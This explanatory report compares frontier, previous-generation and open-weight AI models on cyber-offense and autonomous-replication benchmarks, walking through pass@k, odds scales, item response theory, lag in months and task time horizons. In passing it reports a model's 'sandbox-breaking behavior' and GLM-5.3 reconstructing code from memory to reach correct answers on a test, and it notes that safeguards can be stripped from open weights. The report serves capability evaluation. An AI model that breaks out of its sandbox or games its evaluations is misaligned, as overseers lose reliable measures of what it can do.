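# How far apart frontier, previous-generation and open-weight AI models are on cyber offense and autonomous replication tests

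## What is being compared, and how is a gap between models measured?

Tests of cyber offense measure how well an AI model can break into computer systems. Some are short security puzzles, and others are simulated attacks on company networks that would take a human expert twenty hours or more. Tests of autonomous replication measure whether a model can obtain computing resources, run copies of itself on other machines and keep those copies running without human help. In both kinds of test, the model works as an agent, which means it uses software to enter commands, reads the output and chooses its next step.

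The distance between models on these tests matters mainly because the strongest models are closed. Their developers keep the parameters, the numbers set by training, on their own servers, so they can monitor users, block requests or withdraw the model. They permanently lose these controls if they release the model as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, treats the delay between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards.

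### The models

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the date under discussion. So far, the frontier models on these tests have all been closed. In early December 2026, the frontier consists of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A previous-generation model is a closed model that its developer or a rival has since surpassed. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are already previous-generation models, though Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported their release only in September. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is also a previous-generation model.

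Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The most important ones for this comparison are Chinese: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 series, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* identifies GLM-5.3 as the best of them on cyber tasks in October 2026.

Restricted access complicates this ordering, because subscribers to a frontier model may get a previous-generation model's answers to some cyber requests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, with different rules on who may use it and for what. Fable is on general sale, but its classifiers (programs that screen requests) block penetration testing and exploit generation, and the previous-generation Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked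 requests instead. Organizations that pass Anthropic's vetting can use Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

Testers mostly measure models with fewer safeguards than the public version has. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the capabilities of closed models with system-level safeguards off, but did not remove any tendency to refuse that the models had learned in training. Such scores show what a vetted customer or the developer's own staff could get from a closed model, and overstate what the public could get. This difference in access hardly exists for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

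Results reported under one model name can also come from different versions of the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces a dispute from last spring to this problem. Claude Mythos Preview existed as an early checkpoint, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyber tasks, and as a much stronger version that selected partners received in April. People who called Mythos and GPT-5.5 equal were often looking at results for the checkpoint.

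### The tests

| Kind of test | What the model gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task (CTF) | A self-contained security puzzle | Retrieving a hidden string |
| Vulnerability discovery | Software, with no word of where a flaw lies | Finding a genuine flaw |
| Exploit development | A known flaw | Working unauthorized access or control, sometimes with part marks for progress |
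| Cyber range | A starting point on a simulated network | Reaching the final objective, or the number of steps completed toward it |
| Replication suite | A computer, tools and the instruction to spread | Copies that run on other machines and stay running, or single steps toward that |

Tests in the same row can still reward different things. ExploitBench, built at Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It awards up to 16 marks per flaw, for steps ranging from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker likes. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and gives credit only for that final step. A model that got halfway on every flaw would score about 50% on ExploitBench and zero on ExploitGym.

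Ranges also differ in how they are scored. On The Last Ones, a 32-step range with about 20 machines, AISI reports the average number of steps a model completes. Its newest range, Zero Energy, has a single objective, administrative control of a fictional company's research systems, and no planted route to it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the outcome as solved or not solved.

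Tests also don't always separate discovery from exploitation. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark measures discovery almost purely, by counting how many of 1,829 already published flaws a model finds again. FrontierCyber, from the security company Irregular, sets objectives on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws, so a model may have to both find a flaw and exploit it. Readers can't tell from a low FrontierCyber score whether the model failed to find flaws or failed to exploit them.

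Four bodies run or compile most of the tests. AISI belongs to the British government and has tracked the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023. CAISI, its American counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and compares American with Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many testers into common indices. Irregular works with developers, including OpenAI, to test their models.

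### Points of score, and how many tries

The plainest statement of a gap is in points: one model solves 40% of the tasks, another 60%, and they are 20 points apart. Before comparing two such percentages it is worth checking how many tries each model had. Testers write pass@k for the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k attempts; pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. If a model solves a given task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then

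pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a weaker model solves a task 20% of the time and a stronger one 50%, the gap between them is 30 percentage points. With twelve independent attempts each, the weaker model has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once and the stronger nearly 100%, so the gap shrinks to 7 points even though neither model has changed. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that lacks a necessary idea tends to lack it every time, so actual scores rise with more attempts but more slowly than this calculation implies. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's average success rate on ten long attack scenarios was 59%, but it solved nine of the ten at least once.

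Testers differ in how many attempts they allow a model at each task. Epoch AI's survey of about fifteen cyber benchmarks found that most used pass@1, while Anthropic's smart contract test used pass@8, OpenAI's CTF suite pass@12 and OpenAI's ranges pass@16. Scores over many attempts are more informative when an attacker can keep trying on a private copy of the software. Pass@1 is more informative for attacks on a monitored network, where the first failure may alert the defenders.

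The token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, also varies between tests. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones. CAISI capped its CTF runs at one million and counted each input token as a small fraction of a token. Percentages from runs with different budgets are not directly comparable.

### Odds

Points also have a defect that no care over attempts will cure: their meaning changes along the scale. Suppose that one model solves 95% of some set of tasks and another 98%. They are three points apart, which looks like nothing. But the first fails on five tasks in a hundred and the second on two. Odds bring this out. If p is the probability of success,

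odds = p / (1 − p)

so that 95% gives odds of 19 (nineteen successes for each failure) and 98% gives odds of 49. The stronger model's odds are 2.6 times as high. Between 50% and 53%, also three points, the ratio is only 1.13. The difference near the top has practical weight when successes must follow one another. In a chain of twenty steps, a model with a 95% chance at each step gets through 36% of the time, and a model with a 98% chance gets through 67% of the time.

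CAISI reports its results on a scale of this sort, on which a difference of D points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(D/400). A 400-point lead therefore means ten times the odds, and a 200-point lead about three times. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI scored that model at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1260 for general ability, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. The resulting gap in success rates depends on the task. Where DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time, a gap of 51 percentage points. The gap is 43 percentage points where DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds 50% of the time and GPT-5.5 should succeed 93%, and less than five where the rates are 95% and 99.6%.

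A 400-point increase on CAISI's scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 20% chance of success to 71%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* described it as a tenfold jump in probability, which cannot be right in general because a model that starts at 20% would end at 200%.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. For example, in Irregular's results, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol look nearly equal on short network-attack tasks, where they scored 100% and 94%, but they scored 59% and 27% on the long scenarios.

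Converting to odds is only a limited help, because near a 100% success rate the odds depend on a handful of tasks. On a benchmark of 40 tasks, solving 38 gives odds of 19 to 1 and solving 39 gives odds of 39 to 1, so one lucky run can roughly double the figure. At 100% the odds are infinite, so no ratio can express the result on Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

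The highest achievable score may also be well below 100%. Epoch AI found that roughly 5% of the tasks in CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce crashes from a description, describe the flaw too vaguely to be solvable as intended. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60–70% of the flaws in its test allow the full control needed to pass. Epoch AI therefore rescales ExploitGym scores to a maximum of 65%. Rescaling can greatly change the measured gap between models. A raw score of 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5, but after rescaling it becomes 92%, with odds of 12.

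Tests that are too hard can also hide a gap between models. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of FrontierCyber's "Elite" challenges, so their scores don't show which model came closer.

### Comparing models that took different tests

Testers retire easy benchmarks and add hard ones, so old and new models have rarely attempted the same tasks. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes them comparable by estimating the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together. Suppose model A solves half of an easy suite and model B solves half of a hard one (odds of 1 each). Because the suites differ, these scores alone cannot rank the two models. But a third model, C, has taken both suites and solved 80% of the easy one (odds of 4) and 20% of the hard one (odds of ¼). C's odds are therefore four times A's on the easy suite, and B's are four times C's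 on the hard suite. If those ratios carry over from one suite to the other, B has sixteen times A's odds, or a lead of about 480 points on CAISI's scale.

The real calculation does this for dozens of models and thousands of tasks at once. CAISI uses the simplest form, in which a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The log odds are therefore θ − δ. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty δ cancels from the difference between their log odds, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task in the pool.

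That assumption is strong, because if open-weight models keep up on puzzles but fall behind on whole networks, a single number averages the two, and the result depends on the mix of tasks in the pool. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relaxes the assumption by giving each benchmark its own slope, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which fixes GPT-5 at 150, a model needs about 35 extra points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper one. An 8-point lead therefore multiplies the odds of success by 1.9 on WeirdML and by 5.4 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI's points and CAISI's points are different units and can't be compared directly.

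Item response theory may not suit AI evaluation well. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method's standard tools were developed for human exams, whereas AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and fewer test-takers, whose abilities cluster together. CAISI's general scale, for example, is based on 35 models. Sparse data adds to the uncertainty. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than any other model's.

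### Lag

A model's lag, in months, is the time between its release and that of the earliest frontier model that did as well. On its short tasks, AISI matched GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which gives a lag of four months. On its cyber ranges, AISI matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which gives a lag of seven months.

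The lag in days is intuitive, but it can change for reasons unrelated to the models, such as the passage of time. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro equaled Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index 64 days after Fable's release. By December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and 93 days had passed since Fable's release. Both figures are fair measures of lag, the first on the day the open-weight model appeared and the second as of December 3.

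The lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier moves. If frontier models gain 50 points a month, a model 400 points behind lags by eight months. If they gain 100 points a month, the lag is only four months, though the gap in odds is the same. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) give both measures for general ability, four months and 8 index points, and add that 8 points is about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

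The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use. Mythos Preview went to selected partners in April 2026, and measuring from that date gives a longer lag than measuring from general release.

The choice of tests probably matters most. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, its V4 Pro model looked about as good as models two months old. CAISI, which had committed to its set of tests in advance, found it level with GPT-5, then eight months old. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of a wider set of results, similarly found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. According to the analysis, some of the private gap may come from the outside companies that host open models for testing, since they can serve degraded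 versions. CAISI avoided that problem with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by running both on its own servers.

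## Are gaps in overall cyber scores larger or smaller than the general ones?

Epoch AI's figures show open-weight models further behind on cyber tests than on general ones. CAISI measured both gaps for a single model and found the cyber gap smaller. The results differ partly because they cover different dates and models, but more because they count different tests as "general".

| Tester | Open-weight models | General lag | Cyber lag |
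|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models up to October 2025 | 3 months | – |
| Edwards and Emberson, for Epoch AI | Leading models, January to May 2026 | 4 months | – |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, in October 2026 | – | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 8 months | – |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6 months | 4 months |
| AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | – | 6–10 months |
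| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 5 months on short tasks, over 7 on a cyber range |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | – | 4 months on short tasks, 7 on a cyber range |
| Sebastian Raschka, in HeadTopics | Kimi K3.1 Pro, in December 2026 | 3 months | – |

### A general index and a cyber index

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports Epoch AI's cyber estimate, which comes from an index called the Cyber-ECI. Epoch AI first assembled the index in June 2026, using a modified version of its general method and scores from fifteen benchmarks and suites that other organizations had run.

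| What the model has to do | Benchmarks in the Cyber-ECI, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Solve short puzzles | AISI's CTF suites, Cybench, InterCode-CTF, OpenAI's CTF suite |
| Crash or exploit vulnerable software | CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CVE-Bench, SCONE-Bench, XBOW-Web |
| Attack a network or complete a long scenario | AISI's ranges, OpenAI's ranges, CyScenarioBench |
| Turn plain-language requests into shell commands | NL2Bash |
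| Write rules that detect attacks | CTI-REALM |

The index mostly measures exploit development and includes little vulnerability discovery, because Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated test of finding flaws in source code. Mythos Preview had nearly saturated Cybench and CyberGym by the spring, so the separation among top models comes largely from newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Three of the entries (OpenAI's CTF suite, its cyber ranges and its version of CVE-Bench) use results from OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports the company publishes with its own new models. Chinese open-weight models are therefore scored only on the remaining tests, which makes their scores less certain.

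The general index has wide margins of error too. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April, scored 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150 and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 158.2, so the interval covers more than eight months of frontier progress. For nearly all recent models, the interval extends further above the score than below it, by similar amounts. This suggests that the models share much of the error and that the gap between two of them is more certain than either score. Individual models can also lag by more than the four-month average. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

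The size of the lag also depends on the date it is counted from. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). If the six to seven months are counted back from August, GLM-5.3 matched the top closed models of January or February. But *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) seems to count from October, since it compares the best open-weight model at that time with the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. That would mean GLM-5.3 matched the top closed models of March or April and was only four or five months behind at release.

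Anthropic's tests are consistent with the shorter lag estimate. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, treat GLM-5.3 as bringing to open-weight models the abilities that Mythos Preview introduced in April. Kumari reports that the two models built 50 and 56 complete exploits in 410 attempts on ExploitBench. However, one benchmark is weak evidence for a lag on the whole index.

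### The general lag in autumn 2026

The May estimate of four months is too old to compare with a cyber estimate from October, because frontier progress sped up in between. The frontier score on Epoch AI's general index rose about 8 points in the eight and a half months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. It rose nearly 16 more in the next six and a half months, reaching 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

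Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, made an estimate closer to the right date, putting the general lag at about 4.4 months using data up to September 1, 2026. It fitted trends to the research group METR's measurements of models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* adds that Mozilla advocates for open models and that its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy. Mozilla's estimate nevertheless agrees well with the others.

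Raschka estimated the gap on December 3 at about three months, using a general index kept fixed at its first version so that old and new models share a scale. In the same data, most open-weight models lagged by two to six months at release. Kimi K3 lagged by 95 days and Amazon's Ergo by 175.

The general lag in autumn 2026 was therefore 3 to 4.5 months, and the cyber lag was 4 to 7 months. Open-weight models still look further behind on cyber, but the difference is smaller than it seems when October's cyber figure is compared with the previous year's general lag of three months. The estimates also cover different models. Raschka's dates imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in early November, after Barry had measured GLM-5.3.

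Some estimates of the general lag are as long as the cyber ones. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a visual reasoning test about assembling IKEA furniture. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones. That range is an analyst's overall judgment, not an index result, but if it is right, a cyber lag of six or seven months is at the short end of normal.

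### One model, measured both ways

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 avoids the mismatch of dates and models, because the same staff tested one model in the same weeks with the same statistical method. CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The cyber lag was therefore about two months shorter than the overall lag.

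CAISI fitted the overall and cyber scores separately, but four of the fifteen benchmarks behind the overall score appear to be cyber tests. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on cyber than overall, so without those four tests its overall score would probably show a lag of more than six months.

Software engineering accounts for some of the longer overall lag. PortBench is a non-public test in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it, while Opus 4.6, which matched it on cyber, scored 60% in CAISI's spring evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which are both newer than Opus 4.6.

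DeepSeek V4 Pro was closer to the frontier on short cyber tasks than on general ones, though different testers measured the two lags. CAISI found it eight months behind the frontier overall, while AISI found that it matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on short cyber tasks. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new. Its lag there was perhaps about as long as its general lag.

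AISI gives less weight to its range results because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also notes that a model may stall on a range because it lacks cyber skill or because it cannot carry out long plans of any kind. If planning is the obstacle, the longer lag on ranges reflects a general weakness rather than a lack of cyber skill.

AISI's estimates of the cyber lag have fallen from 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly over a similar period, from three months to four. AISI does not take its trend as a forecast, because the lag is measured only against closed models that open-weight models have already matched. Those that GLM-5.2 matched date from February 2026 or earlier, before the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

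Unlike GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 compares worse with frontier models on cyber tests than on general ones. Moonshot AI planned to publish its weights by July 27, 2026. Counting back Raschka's 95-day gap from that date gives April 23, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so the two models were probably about equal on Raschka's general index. On ExploitBench, however, UK AISI and CAISI measured 32% for Kimi K3, while CAISI had recorded 40.7% for GPT-5.5. Whether an open-weight model looks better on cyber or on general tests seems to depend on the model.

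### The gap in odds

A lag in months does not show how far apart two models are on any one test. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 allow a conversion to odds, on the scale where 400 points stand for a tenfold difference. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Mythos Preview 89.6%:

odds of GLM-5.2 = 75.3 / 24.7 = 3.05

odds of Mythos Preview = 89.6 / 10.4 = 8.62

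The ratio is about 2.8, and 400 times its base-10 logarithm is about 180 points. This table shows the same calculation for five other benchmarks and two more closed models.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Gap to Mythos Preview | Gap to GPT-5.5 | Gap to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 92.9% | 36 | 120 | −11 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74.5% | 83.0% | 89 | 44 | 49 |
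| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 75.3% | 89.6% | 180 | 58 | 138 |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 39.3% | 65.6% | 188 | 227 | 64 |
| ExploitBench (exploit development) | 21.4% | 57.2% | 276 | 161 | 142 |
| PortBench (programming, non-public) | 41.7% | 80.1% | 300 | 278 | 134 |

The conversion is only illustrative for SWE-Bench Verified, ExploitBench and PortBench, because CAISI gives partial credit on all three. Sampling error also matters, because the 1.5-percentage-point difference between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on GPQA is smaller than its standard error.

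GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview by an average of 232 points on the two cyber tests and 151 on the four others. The cyber gap to the strongest model was therefore larger in odds, but it was smaller in months because the cyber frontier had just advanced very fast and most of the gap was recent. On CTF-Archive, Opus 4.6 scored 46%, which put it about 48 points ahead of GLM-5.2, so about 140 of the 188 points between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview opened up between February and April 2026. On PortBench, by contrast, GLM-5.2 was already about 129 points behind Opus 4.6.

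### Is saturation the explanation?

The widest gap in the table is on a programming test, so whether a test is cyber or general can't be the main factor in the size of the gap. Gaps may instead be small on saturated tests and large on unsaturated ones, whatever the subject. The gap to Mythos Preview is smallest on GPQA, where all the models score above 90%, and among the largest on ExploitBench, where none reaches 60%.

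Faulty questions may also make the gap on GPQA look smaller than it is. If 4% of its answer key were wrong, rescaling the scores of GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview to a maximum of 96% would raise the gap between them from 36 points to about 71. Saturated tests say little about the gap between two models. Both models scored 95% or more on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, yet Mythos Preview leads by 180 and 121 points on two of them and GLM-5.2 leads by 148 on the other.

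But saturation cannot be the whole explanation. Mythos Preview scored about the same on FrontierScience (83.0%) as on PortBench (80.1%), yet its lead over GLM-5.2 was 89 points on FrontierScience and 300 on PortBench. The tests differ in at least two other ways: FrontierScience is public and requires short answers, while PortBench is not public and requires long work as an agent.

CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro helps to separate these differences. GPT-5.5 scored between 78% and 81% on four of its general tests, so the four were about equally close to saturation. Two were public, and CAISI had kept the third, PortBench, private. The fourth, ARC-AGI-2, is a set of abstract visual puzzles, and CAISI used questions from it that only a few outside parties may have seen. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by the following margins, in points on the odds scale.

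| | Public test | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to set problems | FrontierScience: 48 | ARC-AGI-2: 258 |
| Work as an agent | SWE-Bench Verified: 70 | PortBench: 262 |

The gap differed by about 200 points depending on whether developers could have seen the questions, but barely changed with whether the model worked as an agent. The comparison with Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern. Opus trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro by 18 points on FrontierScience and led by only 48 on SWE-Bench Verified, but it led by 120 on ARC-AGI-2 and 112 on PortBench.

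Four benchmarks and two closed models are not much evidence, and GLM-5.2 is an exception. It trailed Opus 4.8 by about as much on SWE-Bench Verified (138) as on PortBench (134). But Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 came within about four percentage points of Opus 4.8 on the public Terminal-Bench, and on PortBench it was 19 behind.

The cyber tests don't fit this pattern well, because CTF-Archive and ExploitBench are public and still show wide gaps. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by about 286 points on CTF-Archive, slightly more than on the held-out general tests, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score there from a subset of the tasks. The gaps may be wide because developers of open-weight models have had little reason to prepare for cyber benchmarks. Z.ai, for example, published coding results for GLM-5.2 but no cyber results. If so, cyber tests show roughly the same gap as a general test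 that nobody has trained for, and general indices show smaller gaps because they include many tests that developers use to advertise their products.

### Public benchmarks, private benchmarks and hosting

The analysis that found public benchmarks to understate the gap by almost half covered 17 benchmarks, none of them designed as a cyber test. It measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model crossing the same score threshold, with thresholds usually set five percentage points apart. The recent gap was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten on the eight private ones. Epoch AI puts the cyber lag at six to seven months, between the two ranges, and AISI puts it at four to seven, which overlaps the public range. Open-weight models are, if anything, closer to the frontier on cyber than on private general tests.

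The authors suspect that developers of open-weight models have let some benchmark questions into their training data, trained toward the tests, or both, which would make the gap look too short. Weaknesses in the authors' data could also make it look too long. Benchmark owners usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to cross a threshold early by luck. Some of the private tests were also less private for closed developers. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and if that raised its scores, closed models crossed the thresholds too early.

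Poor hosting could bias the comparison in the same direction, mainly on private tests. Owners of private benchmarks often avoid a Chinese developer's own service to keep their questions secret, and instead rent the model from another company, which may host it poorly. Owners of public benchmarks have less reason to do this, so poor hosting could explain part of the difference between private and public results.

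CAISI's evidence suggests that hosting explains only a small part of the lag. For its self-hosted copy of GLM-5.2, CAISI used the compressed format that Z.ai appears to use for customers, and checked the installation by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. The overall lag was still six months, and it was eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI also hosted itself. Small setup choices can still affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, a bigger difference than the gap between the models on those tests. AISI expects its cyber results to slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it did not tune its setup to them.

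Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes how memory can also distort cyber scores. Testers at Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory. This sometimes gave it an early clue and sometimes confirmed a flaw it had already found. Cutting off the internet does not prevent this. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memory inflates scores for both open and closed models, and its net effect on the gap is unknown.

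All these lags are for users who can run the best open-weight model at full strength, which takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's weights fill about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's configuration for it lists at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. In Mozilla's figures, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server is about 10 index points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip is about 23 points below. Someone limited to one machine is further behind the frontier than the published lags, unless they rent the best open-weight model from a hosting company, which can monitor how they use it.

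## What is a lag of several months worth, and how big is one model generation?

A lag of four to seven months can mean a large or small difference in ability, depending on how fast frontier models improve. Converting months into ability requires a measure that grows at a known rate. The closest is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. If the time horizon of frontier models doubles every six months, a model six months behind can complete tasks half as long.

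### How testers estimate a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It starts by timing people. For most tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays experts to make an attempt under roughly the same conditions as the model, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model around eight times on each task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

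p = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^a)

where t is the time a skilled human needs, H is the model's time horizon and a sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula of item response theory with human time in place of difficulty. A task of length H has a 50% chance of success whatever the value of a.

Suppose a is 1 and H is three hours. The model then succeeds on 75% of one-hour tasks, 50% of three-hour tasks and 25% of nine-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of 45 minutes or less. A horizon at 80% reliability is therefore much shorter than one at 50%, and the two are not comparable.

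Sean Peters, a software engineer, applied the method to hacking in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), a self-funded hobby project. The study used five benchmarks, with tasks ranging from single terminal commands to competition puzzles that took the fastest team 25 hours. The best models had a horizon of six minutes, and horizons were doubling about every five months. The study had clear weaknesses, because each model had one attempt per task and Peters estimated most of the human times with help from an AI model.

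Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit that grew out of this work, then ran a larger study. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, described the main changes: real software flaws in addition to puzzles, several runs per task, and time estimates from a security professional. The finished study used 291 tasks from seven benchmarks and drew on ten professionals. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes its results. Time horizons doubled every 9.8 months for frontier models since 2019 and every 5.7 months for those since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both from February 2026, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. GLM-5, the newest open-weight model in the study, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

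Most of the rise from six minutes to three hours in under a year must come from changes in the tasks, the budgets and above all the estimates of how long the tasks take people, rather than from progress. The rise is 31-fold, and a doubling time of 5.7 months would give only about a threefold increase. Peters first estimated that the easiest puzzles in InterCode-CTF, a set for beginners, take people 10 seconds. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the Lyptus study, puts them at 4.5 minutes. If testers overestimate every human time by the same factor, the horizons are too long by that factor, but the doubling time is unaffected. Doubling times are therefore more trustworthy than horizons, though uneven errors can distort both.

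### How fast cyber horizons have grown

AISI used its short cyber tasks to estimate a doubling time of 8 months as of November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others. The February figure is for 80% reliability, a stricter standard than Lyptus's. At 80% reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

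| Estimate | Tasks | Reliability | Period covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original paper | Software | 50% | Since 2019 | 7 months |
| Peters, 2025 | Cyber | 50% | Since 2019 | 5 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Cyber | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Cyber | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | – | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
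| AISI, from METR's data, 2026 | Software | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

The recent estimates agree fairly well, considering how few models each includes. AISI recalculated its February figure leaving out each model in turn, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

AISI has not published a newer doubling time, and its tasks are probably too short to measure one. The longest takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, so the tests show that both models were above the earlier trend but not how far above. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (December 2026) quoted AISI as seeing no evidence that the acceleration would slow. This is a judgment, not a measurement, but it suggests that the 4.7-month doubling time is now, if anything,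 too long.

### Token budgets

A horizon also depends on the token budget. Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus allowed ten million. This 3.4-fold increase is 1.76 doublings. At one doubling every 5.7 months, using five times the tokens raised the model's horizon as much as ten months of frontier progress would.

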